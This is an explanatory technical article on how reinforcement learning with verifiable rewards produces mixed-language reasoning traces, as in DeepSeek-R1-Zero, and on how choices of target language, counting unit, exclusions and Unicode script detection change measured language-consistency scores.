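# Measuring language mixing in reasoning traces trained by reinforcement learning

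## How reinforcement learning produces mixed-language reasoning

A reasoning model mixes languages when the text it writes before its answer uses more than one natural language, or a language other than the intended one. For example, it may reason in English about a question asked in Korean, or begin a solution in Chinese and add English terms, then whole English paragraphs. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Other models mix languages too. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reproduces a passage of reasoning that switches from English to Chinese and back, and reports that mixing is most common when the question is in neither language.

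### Reasoning traces and verifiable rewards

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. The target language is the language the trace is supposed to be in, usually that of the question. Off-language text is any natural-language text in the trace that is in another language. Formulas and code belong to no natural language, so equations in a Chinese solution do not count as off-language text.

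Users read reasoning traces, and developers also search them for signs of what a model is about to do. Sullivan and Koller (2026) warn in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that illegible traces make a model's intentions and future actions harder to determine.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical score, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes the score from an automatic check of the final answer. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RLVR as replacing learned reward models with simple pass/fail checks. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's answer with the reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In its basic form, the check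 ignores the steps leading to the answer. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the model to reproduce worked examples token by token, including the language they are written in.

An RLVR run consists of hundreds or thousands of small parameter updates. During the run, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Researchers can give the same questions to successive checkpoints to see when off-language text appears and whether accuracy changes with it.

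### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Much of the research on language mixing uses an RLVR algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek project on mathematical reasoning, introduced it. One GRPO update on one question works as follows.

1. The model samples a group of G answers to the question, each with its own trace. Sampling is random, so the answers differ.
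2. The automatic check gives each answer i a reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

4. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose two answers in a group of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing.

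The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in a completion gets the same advantage. In the gradient that *DeepSeekMath* derives, this advantage multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability. An update on a successful English trace therefore raises the probability of its English words along with its arithmetic, whether or not the English contributed to the success.

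Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes extra weight. A single correct answer in a group of eight has an advantage of about 2.65, compared with 1.0 for each correct answer when half the group is correct. The textbook treats this as a bias toward questions whose answers vary little in correctness. It mentions a 2025 proposal to drop the division, although this shrinks the signal from questions the model almost always fails. If the only correct answer to a hard Korean question happens to be in English, the English trace gets the large advantage.

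GRPO restrains changes to the model by clipping how far an answer's probability can affect a single update and by penalising divergence from a reference copy of the model. A model that changes language diverges a long way from its reference, but the penalty only weakly restrained this in DeepSeek's run because the developers periodically replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model.

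### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek first described R1-Zero in January 2025 and published an account of it in *Nature* later that year. According to the supplement to the *Nature* article, DeepSeek-AI (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the developers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, on 14.8 trillion tokens. They applied GRPO to it directly, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The training questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, all in Chinese or English. The two rewards, neither of which depended on language, were for accuracy and for format, which meant putting the trace and the answer in their marked places.

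The developers reported that R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and combined English and Chinese within one response. They suggested that the base model's pretraining data, which were mostly Chinese and English, "might be the cause" when there is no reward for language consistency. This explains which two languages appear, but not why reinforcement learning should bring the second language into a trace that began in the first. The developers also did not publish how often responses mixed languages.

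DeepSeek began training the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, on a small set of "cold-start" traces. To make them, it sampled outputs from R1-Zero, filtered out wrong and mixed-language ones, and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, translate the reasoning into the language of the question. DeepSeek then added a language-consistency reward, which rises with the share of target-language words in the trace. Some mixing remained, and a Nature Asia (2025) press release on the article listed it among R1's limitations.

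In a test outside DeepSeek, Li and colleagues gave both models MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in English and in Chinese. R1-Zero changed language in 10.9% of its responses to the Chinese problems and in none of its responses to the English ones. R1 changed language in 27.1% of its responses to the Chinese problems, although DeepSeek had trained it to mix less. Li and colleagues suggest that their decoding method may explain the conflict with DeepSeek's report. They always took the most probable next token, whereas DeepSeek had sampled R1-Zero at a temperature of 1.0 when it collected traces for the cold start. The ranking of the two models reverses when mixing is measured by the share of off-language tokens, which made up 0.82% of R1-Zero's text on the Chinese problems and 0.38% of R1's.

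### How a reward for correct answers can favour a language

Sullivan and Koller formally analyze what an outcome-only reward leaves unconstrained. The expected reward is the probability of the correct answer, summed over every possible trace, so a model can exchange one trace for another without losing reward as long as the answer stays equally likely. They prove that a training run in which expected reward never falls can still end arbitrarily far from human language, while supervised fine-tuning keeps the distance below a fixed bound. They measure that distance as a divergence between probability distributions, and note in a footnote that language mixing may not count as drift in this sense, since bilingual people also mix languages. Even if it does, the theorem shows only that the reward permits a change of language. The reward would systematically push a model toward such a change only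 if traces in different languages differed in accuracy.

The advantage formula shows where the push comes from. Take a question on which a share s of the sampled traces is off-language. Let off-language traces reach the correct answer with probability p and target-language traces with probability q, and let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group the mean reward is sp + (1 − s)q, and the average advantages are

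off-language: (1 − s)(p − q)/σ  target language: −s(p − q)/σ

If 10% of the traces are in English and succeed 60% of the time, while the rest are in the target language and succeed 40% of the time, an English trace has an average advantage of about +0.36 and a target-language trace about −0.04. The sign depends only on which language has the higher success rate. If the rates are equal, the average advantage is zero, and if the target language is more accurate, the same reward strengthens it. As English traces become more common, there are more successful ones to reinforce.

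*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (Park et al., 2025) illustrates the process with a Korean word problem. When Vigo's brother was 2, Vigo's age was 10 more than twice his brother's. The brother is now 10, and the question asks for the sum of their ages. Vigo was 14 when his brother was 2, so he is now 22 and the sum is 32. During training, a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, produced one solution in Korean and another in English. Both reached 32, and the English one earned full reward even though the question was in Korean.

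This pair alone gives English no advantage, since the Korean solution received the same reward. The advantage has to come from other questions, which the model solves in English but not in Korean. This model had many of them. Based on the accuracies that Park and colleagues report, before this training it solved about 74% of GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, in English and about 39% in Korean. Yet when they trained it on the Korean GSM8K alone, 94% of the words in its output were still Korean after 2,000 updates. The Korean share fell, to 14.5%, only when they added harder problems. An accuracy gap is evidently not enough. The model must also sample English traces often enough for the reward to act on them, and before training barely 1% of its words on these problems were English. Park and colleagues argue that harder problems widen the gap between the languages. The extra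 weight that GRPO gives to rare successes may also contribute, though they did not test that.

The larger models fit the same pattern. OLMo-2-7B, whose pretraining was mainly in English, solved 35.8% of the GSM8K problems only when they were given in English and 3.1% only when they were given in Chinese. After GRPO on the Chinese version, its traces were almost entirely in English. Llama-3.1-8B already solved about 83% of the Chinese problems before training, which left little room for English to improve its accuracy, and it continued to reason in Chinese. These comparisons are suggestive, but the models differ in many other ways, and accuracy on English questions is only an indirect measure of how accurate English traces would be on Chinese questions.

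*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) provides a cleaner test because the experimenters created the accuracy gap between languages themselves. They fine-tuned a model on about 2,000 school science questions from ARC-Easy, divided into groups A and B. The model learned to answer group A correctly and refuse group B when it reasoned in English, and to do the reverse when it reasoned in Chinese. They then applied reinforcement learning to group B alone, with a reward of 1 or 0 based only on the final answer. The model switched to Chinese reasoning on both groups, and its performance on group A collapsed because it had learned to refuse those questions when reasoning in Chinese. This is strong evidence that rewarding correct answers alone can move a model from one reasoning language to another, although the accuracy gap here was far larger than pretraining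 is likely to produce.

Evidence from ordinary training is weaker. Li and colleagues compared mixed and monolingual responses from checkpoints of a small model during GRPO. Mixed responses scored higher on average at the start (0.438 versus 0.281) and stayed ahead through step 800. At step 1,200, monolingual responses scored higher (0.611 versus 0.555), although the paper's text describes the advantage of mixing as consistent. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each checkpoint had about 64 responses and that only nine were monolingual at step 1,200, too few for a firm conclusion. Li and colleagues call their claim that RLVR promotes mixing preliminary because the models they compared had also gone through other kinds of training.

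Other teams have seen the same drift while studying other questions. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), a study of training data for reasoning, the researchers translated a mathematics dataset into Chinese and found that the model still reasoned in English until they rewarded only answers whose traces were in Chinese. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) calls GRPO-style training "a known amplifier of cross-lingual drift" and cites a case in which an accuracy-only reward reduced a small model's language consistency to zero.

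Studying or correcting language mixing requires a measure of it that can be compared between models and between checkpoints. The conflicting figures for R1-Zero and R1 show how much the result can depend on the unit of counting and the sampling method. Researchers also need to measure whether reducing mixing preserves the reasoning. DeepSeek's cold-start traces were in the language of the question because a second model had translated them, and a model trained on such text might learn to reason in that language or only to write in it. The reasoning is preserved if the answer still depends on the steps in the trace, but a model that has only learned to write in the language produces a trace that looks right to a reader while its answer comes from somewhere else.

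## Choosing the target language, the unit and the exclusions

A consistency score depends on the unit of counting, as the figures for R1 and R1-Zero show. It also depends on the target language and on what researchers exclude. They have made these choices differently and have not always stated them.

### The target language

The usual target is the language of the question. Li and colleagues report the fraction of tokens in a language other than the prompt's. DeepSeek defines its language reward only in terms of a "target language", but R1's cold-start traces were in the language of the question, which implies the same target.

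A program that identifies the language of the whole prompt can pick the wrong target language. DeepSeek inserted every R1-Zero training question into an English template several sentences long, so when the question was short and in Chinese, most of the prompt was English. Some questions, such as an English question about the meaning of a Chinese sentence, have no single language. Researchers have to assign those a target by hand or drop them.

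An explicit instruction about which language to reason in can conflict with the language of the question. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. The resulting models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time, but followed an instruction to "think in English" less than half the time. If a model reasons in Greek about a Greek question despite that instruction, the trace scores 100% when the target is the question's language and 0% when it is the instructed language. Reinforcement learning later raised the rate of following the instruction by 9.1 percentage points. On Greek questions, that improvement would lower a consistency score based on the question's language.

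A third option is to use the trace's own majority language as the target. The score is the share of the trace in its most common language, so in a trace with two languages it cannot fall below 50%. It measures how uniform the trace is, whatever the language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* includes a Japanese question that a model answered entirely in English. That trace scores 100% against its own majority language and 0% against the language of the question.

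Using the majority language as the target can also hide a change of language during training. When Park and colleagues trained the small model OLMo-2-1B on Thai word problems, the Thai share of its words fell from 81.7% to 1.4% and the English share rose from 9.5% to 90.5%. Consistency with the majority language would have risen from about 82% to about 91%, even though that language had changed from Thai to English.

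The language of the question is the best default target if the concern is whether the person asking can read the trace. The instructed language suits a test of whether users can control the model. The trace's majority language is useful only as a supplement, to distinguish a trace that mixes two languages from one that uses the wrong language throughout.

### The unit of counting

DeepSeek's score counts words. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) defines the language-consistency reward as

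Reward_language = Num(Words_target) / Num(Words)

The formula divides the number of target-language words in the trace by the total number of words in it. DeepSeek does not specify how it split text into words, how it assigned a language to each word, or whether a variable name counts as a word, either beside the formula or in the supplement's sections on the training data and on an experiment without the reward. The lack of a rule for splitting text matters especially for Chinese, which has no spaces between words.

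The constructed trace below shows how much the result can vary. It resembles a response that Li and colleagues print, in which Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates in a mix of Chinese and English.

> 首先计算半径。因为 x=0, the angle is undefined. 所以需要检查象限。Wait, 点在 y 轴上。答案是 π/2。

The whole trace reads, in English, "First compute the radius. Because x=0, the angle is undefined. So we need to check the quadrant. Wait, the point is on the y axis. The answer is π/2." The Chinese share, excluding x, y, π and the digits, depends on the unit as follows.

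| Unit | Chinese | English | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters and English letters | 23 | 23 | 50% |
| Words, with each unbroken run of Chinese as one word | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| Words, with the Chinese segmented into words | 14 | 5 | 74% |
| Words, with each Chinese character as one word | 23 | 5 | 82% |

The three word-based rows all fit DeepSeek's formula, so the same trace could earn a language reward of 0.55, 0.74 or 0.82. If the question had been in English, the rewards would be 0.45, 0.26 and 0.18. Counting every Chinese character as a word therefore makes a model look more consistent on Chinese questions and less consistent on English ones.

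A single label for the whole trace hides the mixing. Chinese is the majority language by all of the word counts, so the label would be "Chinese" even though the trace changes language four times. The two languages tie when counted by characters and letters, so the label would then depend on how the program breaks ties.

The first and third rows differ because English words contain more letters than Chinese words contain characters. Let w be the target language's share of the words, a the average number of units in a target-language word, and b the average number in an off-language word. The target language's share of the units is then

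share = wa / (wa + (1 − w)b)

In the constructed trace, w is 14/19, a Chinese word averages about 1.6 characters, and an English word averages 4.6 letters, so the formula gives 50%. The word "undefined" alone has nine letters, as many characters as five or six Chinese words.

If a and b stay roughly constant, the share rises whenever w rises, so a model's checkpoints will usually rank in the same order whether we count characters or segmented words. But the percentages will differ, so the traces that pass a threshold such as "at least 90% in the target language" will depend on the unit.

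Counting unbroken runs is less reliable because formulas affect the result. In the constructed trace, the variable y splits 点在轴上 ("the point is on the axis") into two runs. Without the y, there would be five Chinese runs and five English words, and the Chinese share would fall from 55% to 50% even though the Chinese text had not changed. Park and colleagues split text with simple rules that separate punctuation from words, and they describe no further segmentation for Chinese, Japanese or Thai, which do not normally put spaces between words. If their rules leave each run whole, their method gives those languages less weight in a mixed trace than Korean or Ukrainian, which use spaces.

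Segmented words are the most sensible unit for comparing languages. They require a segmenter, a program that divides text into words, and segmenters do not always agree. For example, a segmenter might treat 轴上 ("on the axis") as one word where the table has two. That would change the result only from 74% to 72%, which is much less than the difference between using segmented words and using runs.

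### Why token shares are hard to compare

Tokens are a convenient unit because the model already produces its text in them, but a word can take more tokens in one language than in another. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that Greek needed 2.32, 2.39 and 2.51 times as many tokens per word as English in their three model families, so they report the length of reasoning in words.

The formula for units also works for tokens, with a and b as tokens per word. If Greek uses 2.4 times as many tokens per word as English, a trace with equal numbers of Greek and English words is about 71% Greek by tokens, and a trace with only 29% Greek words is half Greek by tokens. A token-based score would therefore make a model that mixes Greek with English look more consistent than a model that mixes in the same share of English words with a language closer to English in tokens per word.

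The relative number of tokens two languages need also varies from word to word. Li and colleagues note that "undefined" is one token for the model they studied, while each of the two Chinese equivalents they consider takes two. Some Chinese characters are split between two tokens, neither of which is a character on its own, so a program has to join such tokens before it can label them.

Token shares are still useful for comparing models with the same tokenizer on the same questions. R1-Zero and R1 share a base model, so their off-language token shares are reasonably comparable. QwQ-32B-Preview's share on the same Chinese problems was 4.28%, about five times R1-Zero's. That gap is probably too large for tokenization to explain, but the exact ratio is unreliable because the two models use different tokenizers.

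The number of tokens a language needs per word can also bias the sample of traces. Researchers usually limit how many tokens a model may generate, and the same limit allows only about 40% as many words in Greek as in English. If they discard traces that reach the limit, they will tend to discard a larger share of the Greek ones, and the remaining sample will be more English than the model's full output.

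### What to leave out

Li and colleagues remove formulas and other language-neutral content, then look for switches between Chinese and English. They identify the two languages by the Unicode ranges of the characters. Each filter can also remove ordinary language.

| Text removed | Intended target | What it can wrongly remove |
|---|---|---|
| LaTeX expressions, found by their delimiters | Formulas | Words inside an equation, or prose between two dollar signs |
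| Digits, brackets, operators and Greek letters | Mathematical symbols | The whole text, if the target language is Greek |
| Function names and standard variable names, such as "sin", "ln" and "ab" | Notation | Ordinary words with the same spelling, such as "sin" |
| Single Latin letters | Variables | "I" and "a" |
| Strings of two or three capitals | Labels of points and lines | "NOT", "OK" and abbreviations such as "GCD" |

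LaTeX, the standard notation for typing formulas, often contains words. In the English response to the vase question, one equation begins "Number of daisies = 4 + 7". If the model typed the phrase inside the LaTeX expression, the filter removes three English words along with the arithmetic. Dollar signs cause a different error in word problems about money. A filter that removes everything between two dollar signs would reduce "It costs $90 to plant and earns $10 a year" to "It costs 10 a year".

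The single-letter filter may affect R1 and R1-Zero differently. DeepSeek reports that R1 tends to use "I" in its reasoning, because its cold-start traces were in the first person, while R1-Zero more often uses "we" or no pronoun. The filter removes "I" but keeps "we", so it removes slightly more of R1's English. The difference is probably small, but it comes from writing style rather than language mixing.

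None of these filters removes Chinese words, and all of them except the removal of formulas and symbols act on Latin letters. Their errors therefore mostly cause English to be undercounted, which makes a model look more consistent on Chinese questions than it is. When Li and colleagues forced a model to stay in one language, they used a cruder rule that treated everything between a pair of brackets as mathematics. This rule would exempt the phrase "(or 90 degrees)" in the QwQ response about polar coordinates.

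Filtering too little also distorts the score. If x and y counted as English words in the constructed trace, the Chinese share would fall from 55% to 46% by runs and from 74% to 67% by segmented words. Park and colleagues remove LaTeX and symbols but describe no filter for single letters. One Chinese trace they print is about finding the shortest route through four points, and it lists the distance from A to B, from A to C and so on. Each of these lines has two Latin letters and two runs of Chinese, so it could count as half English under Park and colleagues' rules but would count as entirely Chinese under Li and colleagues' rules.

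Excluded text should be removed from both the numerator and the denominator. If a trace has 60 Chinese words, 20 English words and 20 formulas, its Chinese share is 75% when the formulas are removed from both and 60% when they stay in the denominator. Li and colleagues define their off-language fraction as a share of generated tokens but do not specify whether the total includes tokens in formulas.

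It helps to report the share of output that is in neither the target language nor English, as Park and colleagues' results show. After training on Korean, OLMo-2-1B's output on MATH500 was 0.1% Korean and 73.0% English, which leaves about 27% in neither category. For Llama-3.2-3B after training on Chinese, the Chinese and English shares on GSM8K add up to 102.4%. The total cannot exceed 100% if every word has one label and both shares have the same denominator, so at least one of the figures must come from a different calculation or contain an error.

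Researchers also need to decide whether to count the final answer. DeepSeek's formula covers only the trace, whereas Park and colleagues score the model's output. If a model reasons in English and then summarises the solution in Korean, including the summary raises the Korean share without any change in the reasoning. Answers can also leak into the part of the output reserved for reasoning, as happened in 3.5% of cases in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's fine-tuned models before reinforcement learning. Researchers should count empty traces and traces containing only formulas separately, because the fraction for them is zero divided by zero.

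### Terms, headings, names and quotations

Park and colleagues distinguish three kinds of English in traces that should be in another language. In the first, which they call cross-lingual collapse, the model writes both the reasoning and the answer in English. The second is English structure and terminology in a trace otherwise in the target language, such as "Step 1" or a technical term. The third is text in Latin letters that names something, such as an algorithm, a function or a unit of measurement. In traces that remain largely in the target language, English often makes up 15–20% of the words, and Park and colleagues attribute most of it to the last two kinds.

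Headings such as "Step 1" are ordinary English and easy to translate, so they should count as off-language text. They can have a large effect on a short trace's score. Park and colleagues print a Korean solution about the profit from a lemon tree, with Korean sentences under English headings such as "Initial Investment" and "Time to Break Even". By word count, the solution is about 77% Korean with the headings and entirely Korean without them. Nearly all of the reasoning is in Korean, and a reader without English could follow it. A trace with the decisive quarter of its argument in English could also score 77%, so reporting headings separately helps distinguish the two cases.

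Technical terms are harder to classify. QwQ's Chinese traces contain "Pythagorean identity" and "polynomial long division", both of which have Chinese equivalents. Li and colleagues argue that "undefined" can be more precise than its Chinese equivalents, because one also means "meaningless" and another can suggest that something has not been defined yet. A Chinese mathematician might use the English word for the same reason. But exempting every technical term would hide a habit of using English terms that models can avoid. After training on Ukrainian GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-1.5B translated its headings and terms, and only 0.5% of its words were English.

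It is best to calculate the score twice, once counting every off-language word and once excluding terms on a published list. In the constructed trace, excluding "undefined" raises the Chinese share from 74% to 78% when counting segmented words, and from 50% to 62% when counting characters and letters. The exemption should apply only to terms inside target-language sentences. Otherwise it would remove technical words from wholly English paragraphs and understate how much English the trace contains.

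Names raise a similar problem because some have an established form in the target language. Li and colleagues' examples include both "Cauchy" in Latin letters and its Chinese form, 柯西. Treating the Latin form as language-neutral is reasonable because Chinese writers use it too, but "equation" in "Cauchy equation" should still count as English.

Models also copy text from the question. One of Li and colleagues' problems involves an invented currency of Trinkets, Blinkets and Drinkets. If a Chinese version kept those names in Latin letters, a model could hardly avoid repeating them, and this should not lower its score. Only names and quoted phrases from the question should be exempt. If every word in the prompt were exempt, the English template used for R1-Zero would exempt common words such as "the", "first" and "answer".

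### What to report beside a score

Anyone publishing a consistency score should state the following:

- the target language, how the researchers chose it for each question, and what they did when an instruction conflicted with the language of the question;
- whether the score covers the trace alone or also the answer, and how many traces were empty, contained only formulas or reached the length limit;
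- the unit of counting, including the name and version of any segmenter or tokenizer;
- every exclusion rule and word list, and whether the excluded text also left the denominator;
- the treatment of technical terms, headings, names and text copied from the question, preferably with a second score that counts all of them;
- the share of each off-language language and the share without a label, along with the raw counts;
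- whether the score is an average over traces, in which short and long traces have equal weight, or a share of all the words together.

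## Measuring the target-language fraction by script

If the target language and the off-language text use different writing systems, a program can measure the target-language fraction without a language classifier. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, gives every character a number, and most scripts have their own ranges of numbers, so the program can identify a character's script by looking up its range. This method is fast and needs no training data, but it can't distinguish between languages that share a script.

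### The procedure

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* applies script detection to words. The version of this method below adds the first step and the rule about digits in the fourth step.

1. Convert the text to one standard Unicode form.
2. Remove formulas, code and other language-neutral content.
3. Split the remaining text into units, such as words.
4. Look up the script of every letter in a unit, ignoring digits and punctuation.
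5. If all the letters belong to one script, give the unit that label. If they belong to two or more, label it "mixed". Drop units that contain no letters.
6. Divide the number of units in the target script by the number of all labelled units:

   target fraction = N_target / (N_target + N_English + N_other + N_mixed)

Park and colleagues list Unicode ranges for four scripts as examples: U+AC00–U+D7A3 for Hangul, the Korean script; A–Z and a–z for Latin; U+4E00–U+9FFF and some further ranges for Han, or Chinese characters; and U+0400–U+04FF for Cyrillic. They also trained models on Thai and Japanese but do not give ranges for Thai letters (U+0E00–U+0E7F) or kana, the Japanese syllabic characters (U+3040–U+30FF), so anyone repeating the measurement has to add them.

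The first step matters because Unicode can encode the same text in two ways. The Korean syllable 한 is either one character, U+D55C, or a sequence of three letters with numbers near U+1100. The second form looks identical on screen but lies outside the Hangul range above, so a program could miss Korean text. A standard conversion called NFC joins the letters into one character.

The Latin range, A–Z and a–z, is also too narrow for many languages. It excludes the "é" in the French "équation", so the word would not count as wholly Latin. Extending the range by hand can bring in the multiplication sign ×, which sits among the accented letters at U+00D7. Using the script value that Unicode publishes for each character is safer, because "é" is listed as Latin and × as common to all scripts.

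### Digits and mixed words

Korean attaches number words and grammatical endings directly to digits, as in 90달러가 ("90 dollars"). Park and colleagues label a word only if its characters belong exclusively to one script, and they do not specify how they treat digits inside a word. That treatment can change the measured Korean fraction of the lemon tree solution, which is in Korean with English headings. Without its formulas, the solution has 44 Korean words and 13 English ones, and six of the Korean words contain digits.

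| Rule | Korean | English | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, ignoring digits inside them | 77.2% | 22.8% | 0% |
| Words, with digits preventing a label | 66.7% | 22.8% | 10.5% |
| Letters and syllable characters | 62.4% | 37.6% | 0% |

The second rule lowers the Korean share by more than ten percentage points even though the language has not changed. The effect would be largest on arithmetic problems, where such words are common.

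Park and colleagues put words that combine English letters with another script in a separate class, which they call code-switching tokens. In Korean, ordinary grammar often produces such words. In "GCD는 6이다" ("the GCD is 6"), for example, the first word is an English abbreviation with a Korean particle attached. The separate class avoids counting this word as English, which would overstate the drift, or as Korean, which would hide the abbreviation.

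In Chinese, the size of the mixed class depends on spacing. If a model writes "A 到 B 的距离是 3" ("the distance from A to B is 3"), splitting at the spaces gives two Latin units, two Han units and a number. Without the spaces, the whole statement is one mixed unit, and the Chinese and English shares of the line both fall from 50% to zero. For languages without spaces between words, splitting the text wherever the script changes and then segmenting the Chinese, Japanese or Thai parts into words works better.

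### Counting letters

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* avoids mixed words by counting letters. After removing code and LaTeX, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate the Greek share of a trace t as

g(t) = Greek letters / (Greek letters + Latin letters)

Every letter has one script, so counting by letter requires no splitting and no mixed class. However, as described earlier, the measure depends on word length, so long English words get more weight than short ones.

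The denominator also leaves out every other script. A trace that was half Greek and half Chinese would score 100%, because the Chinese characters are not counted. This could matter for Alibaba's Qwen, one of the models in the study, since Qwen models are known to mix in Chinese. Dividing by the number of letters in all scripts would fix this.

### Mean, median and pass rate

Kirouane and Petrocheilos summarise the per-trace fractions, g, across a test set by reporting the median and a pass rate, the share of traces with g of at least 0.9. On Greek questions, their base model had a median of 0.33, but none of its 1,000 traces reached 0.9. Most traces combined Greek letters with English sentences such as "We need to answer a multiple-choice question in Greek". Only 4.2% were purely English.

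Together, the median and the pass rate show that nearly all the traces were mixed. The pass rate alone could be misread as meaning that the traces were entirely in English. The median doesn't establish that the model did a third of its reasoning in Greek, because the Greek letters could also come from words and answer options copied from the question.

When none of n traces passes, the true pass rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, so the limit for 1,000 traces is about 0.3%. The pass rate was also zero on the full benchmark of 5,156 questions, which lowers the limit to about 0.06%.

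The mean, the median and the pass rate can also rank models differently by consistency. The constructed examples below each contain ten traces.

| Target-language fractions | Mean | Median | Share at or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0% |
| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 90% |
| Six at 1, four at 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 60% |
| Four at 1, six at 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 40% |

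The first two sets have almost the same mean, although every trace in the first contains a little off-language text, perhaps only headings and technical terms, while the second has one trace entirely in the wrong language. The median stays at 1 from the second set to the third, even though three more traces have changed language, and then drops to 0 when two more do. If researchers plotted only the median during training, a gradual spread of English across traces could therefore look like a sudden collapse.

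A pass rate can change sharply when many traces lie near the threshold. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also instructed their fine-tuned Qwen model to reason in English about Greek questions, and 44.8% of the traces counted as English. The scored text could include a final answer line that the prompt required in Greek. Removing that line raised the share to 49.5%.

A trace can also pass with a long passage in another language. If a trace of 3,000 letters contains an English passage of 280 letters, or about 60 words, its Greek share is still 90.7%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos note that a ratio for the whole trace cannot detect such passages, and they labelled individual sentences by hand to look for them.

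Another summary pools the words of all traces before dividing, which gives long traces more weight. The base Qwen model wrote a median of 1,010 words per trace, whereas a version fine-tuned to reason in Greek wrote 150. If one model produced nine Greek traces of 150 words and one English trace of 1,010 words, the mean fraction would be 90% but the pooled fraction would be 57%. Park and colleagues do not say whether their published ratios are means or pooled fractions.

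The full distribution of target-language fractions across traces is the most informative summary. When space is short, a report can keep most of that information by giving the mean and the shares of traces with fractions of at least 0.9, between 0.1 and 0.9, and at most 0.1.

### When the script identifies the language

Script detection is sufficient when the only plausible languages have different scripts. Korean, Greek, Thai and Hindi each use a script that English does not. In a trace that mixes Korean and English, a Hangul word is therefore Korean, and a Latin word is English unless it is a name, a symbol or romanised Korean. Script also separates Chinese from English in the mixed traces of DeepSeek's models. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* uses this separation to control generation by blocking tokens from unwanted scripts. The researchers chose scripts over languages because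 one token can occur in several languages.

English, French, Spanish and Swahili all use Latin letters, so if a model answers a French question entirely in English, a program that counts Latin letters as French scores the trace as 100% French. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* used a classifier to label the language of each line, then measured how widely the lines were spread across languages. Of the six question languages, French had the most mixing in three of the four DeepSeek reasoning models compared. Script detection could have found Chinese in those French traces, but not English.

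Zhu and Wang (2026) address this limitation in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, an October 2026 protocol for an eight-language experiment that does not yet have model results. When two languages both use Latin script, as English, Spanish and Swahili do, they will never treat script detection alone as evidence of the language. They plan to combine it with language identification, a search for points where the language changes, and manual review of a sample. The program may also return "unknown" or "mixed" instead of forcing a language label.

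The same caution should apply to other shared scripts. Chinese and Japanese, two of the protocol's languages, both use Han characters. The Japanese question about roses and dahlias begins 花瓶にバラが4本あります ("There are four roses in the vase"). Three of the eleven characters here, excluding the digit, are Han, so a program that treated all Han characters as Chinese would classify 27% of this ordinary Japanese sentence as Chinese.

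Kana can resolve most such cases. Japanese sentences almost always contain some, and Chinese sentences do not, so a program can treat the Han characters in a sentence with kana as Japanese. This fails for short headings and isolated terms such as 方程式 ("equation"), which is a word in both languages.

Cyrillic has a similar problem. The range that Park and colleagues use covers both Ukrainian and Russian, so their "Ukrainian" ratio is a Cyrillic ratio. Qwen-2.5-1.5B scored 99.3% after training on Ukrainian word problems, but this is only an upper limit on its Ukrainian share because Russian words would have counted too. Some letters distinguish the languages, such as ї in Ukrainian and ы in Russian, but many words contain none of them, such as число ("number"), which is spelled the same in both. The finding that Llama-3.2-3B abandoned Ukrainian still holds, since only 0.3% of its words were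 Cyrillic after training.

Arabic and Persian also share a script. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* reports Persian, English and Chinese in one DeepSeek model's traces for Arabic questions. If the classifier labeled the Persian correctly, script detection would have counted it as Arabic.

Romanised text causes the opposite error. A model that wrote "dabeun 32imnida" for 답은 32입니다 ("the answer is 32") would still be using Korean, but the program would count both words as English. Greek in Latin letters and Chinese in pinyin, its standard romanisation, would lower the target-language fraction in the same way. So "Latin-script share" is a more accurate name than "English share" when a program checks only the script.

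### Reporting the target and English shares separately

Researchers should report the target-language share and the English share separately because text outside the target script is not necessarily English. For example, 27% of OLMo-2-1B's output on MATH500 counted as neither Korean nor English. That text could be mixed words, a third script or words without a label. Park and colleagues tracked mixed words, but their tables do not include the mixed-word share.

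The target and English shares can add up to less than 100% because the total also includes mixed, other and unlabelled units.

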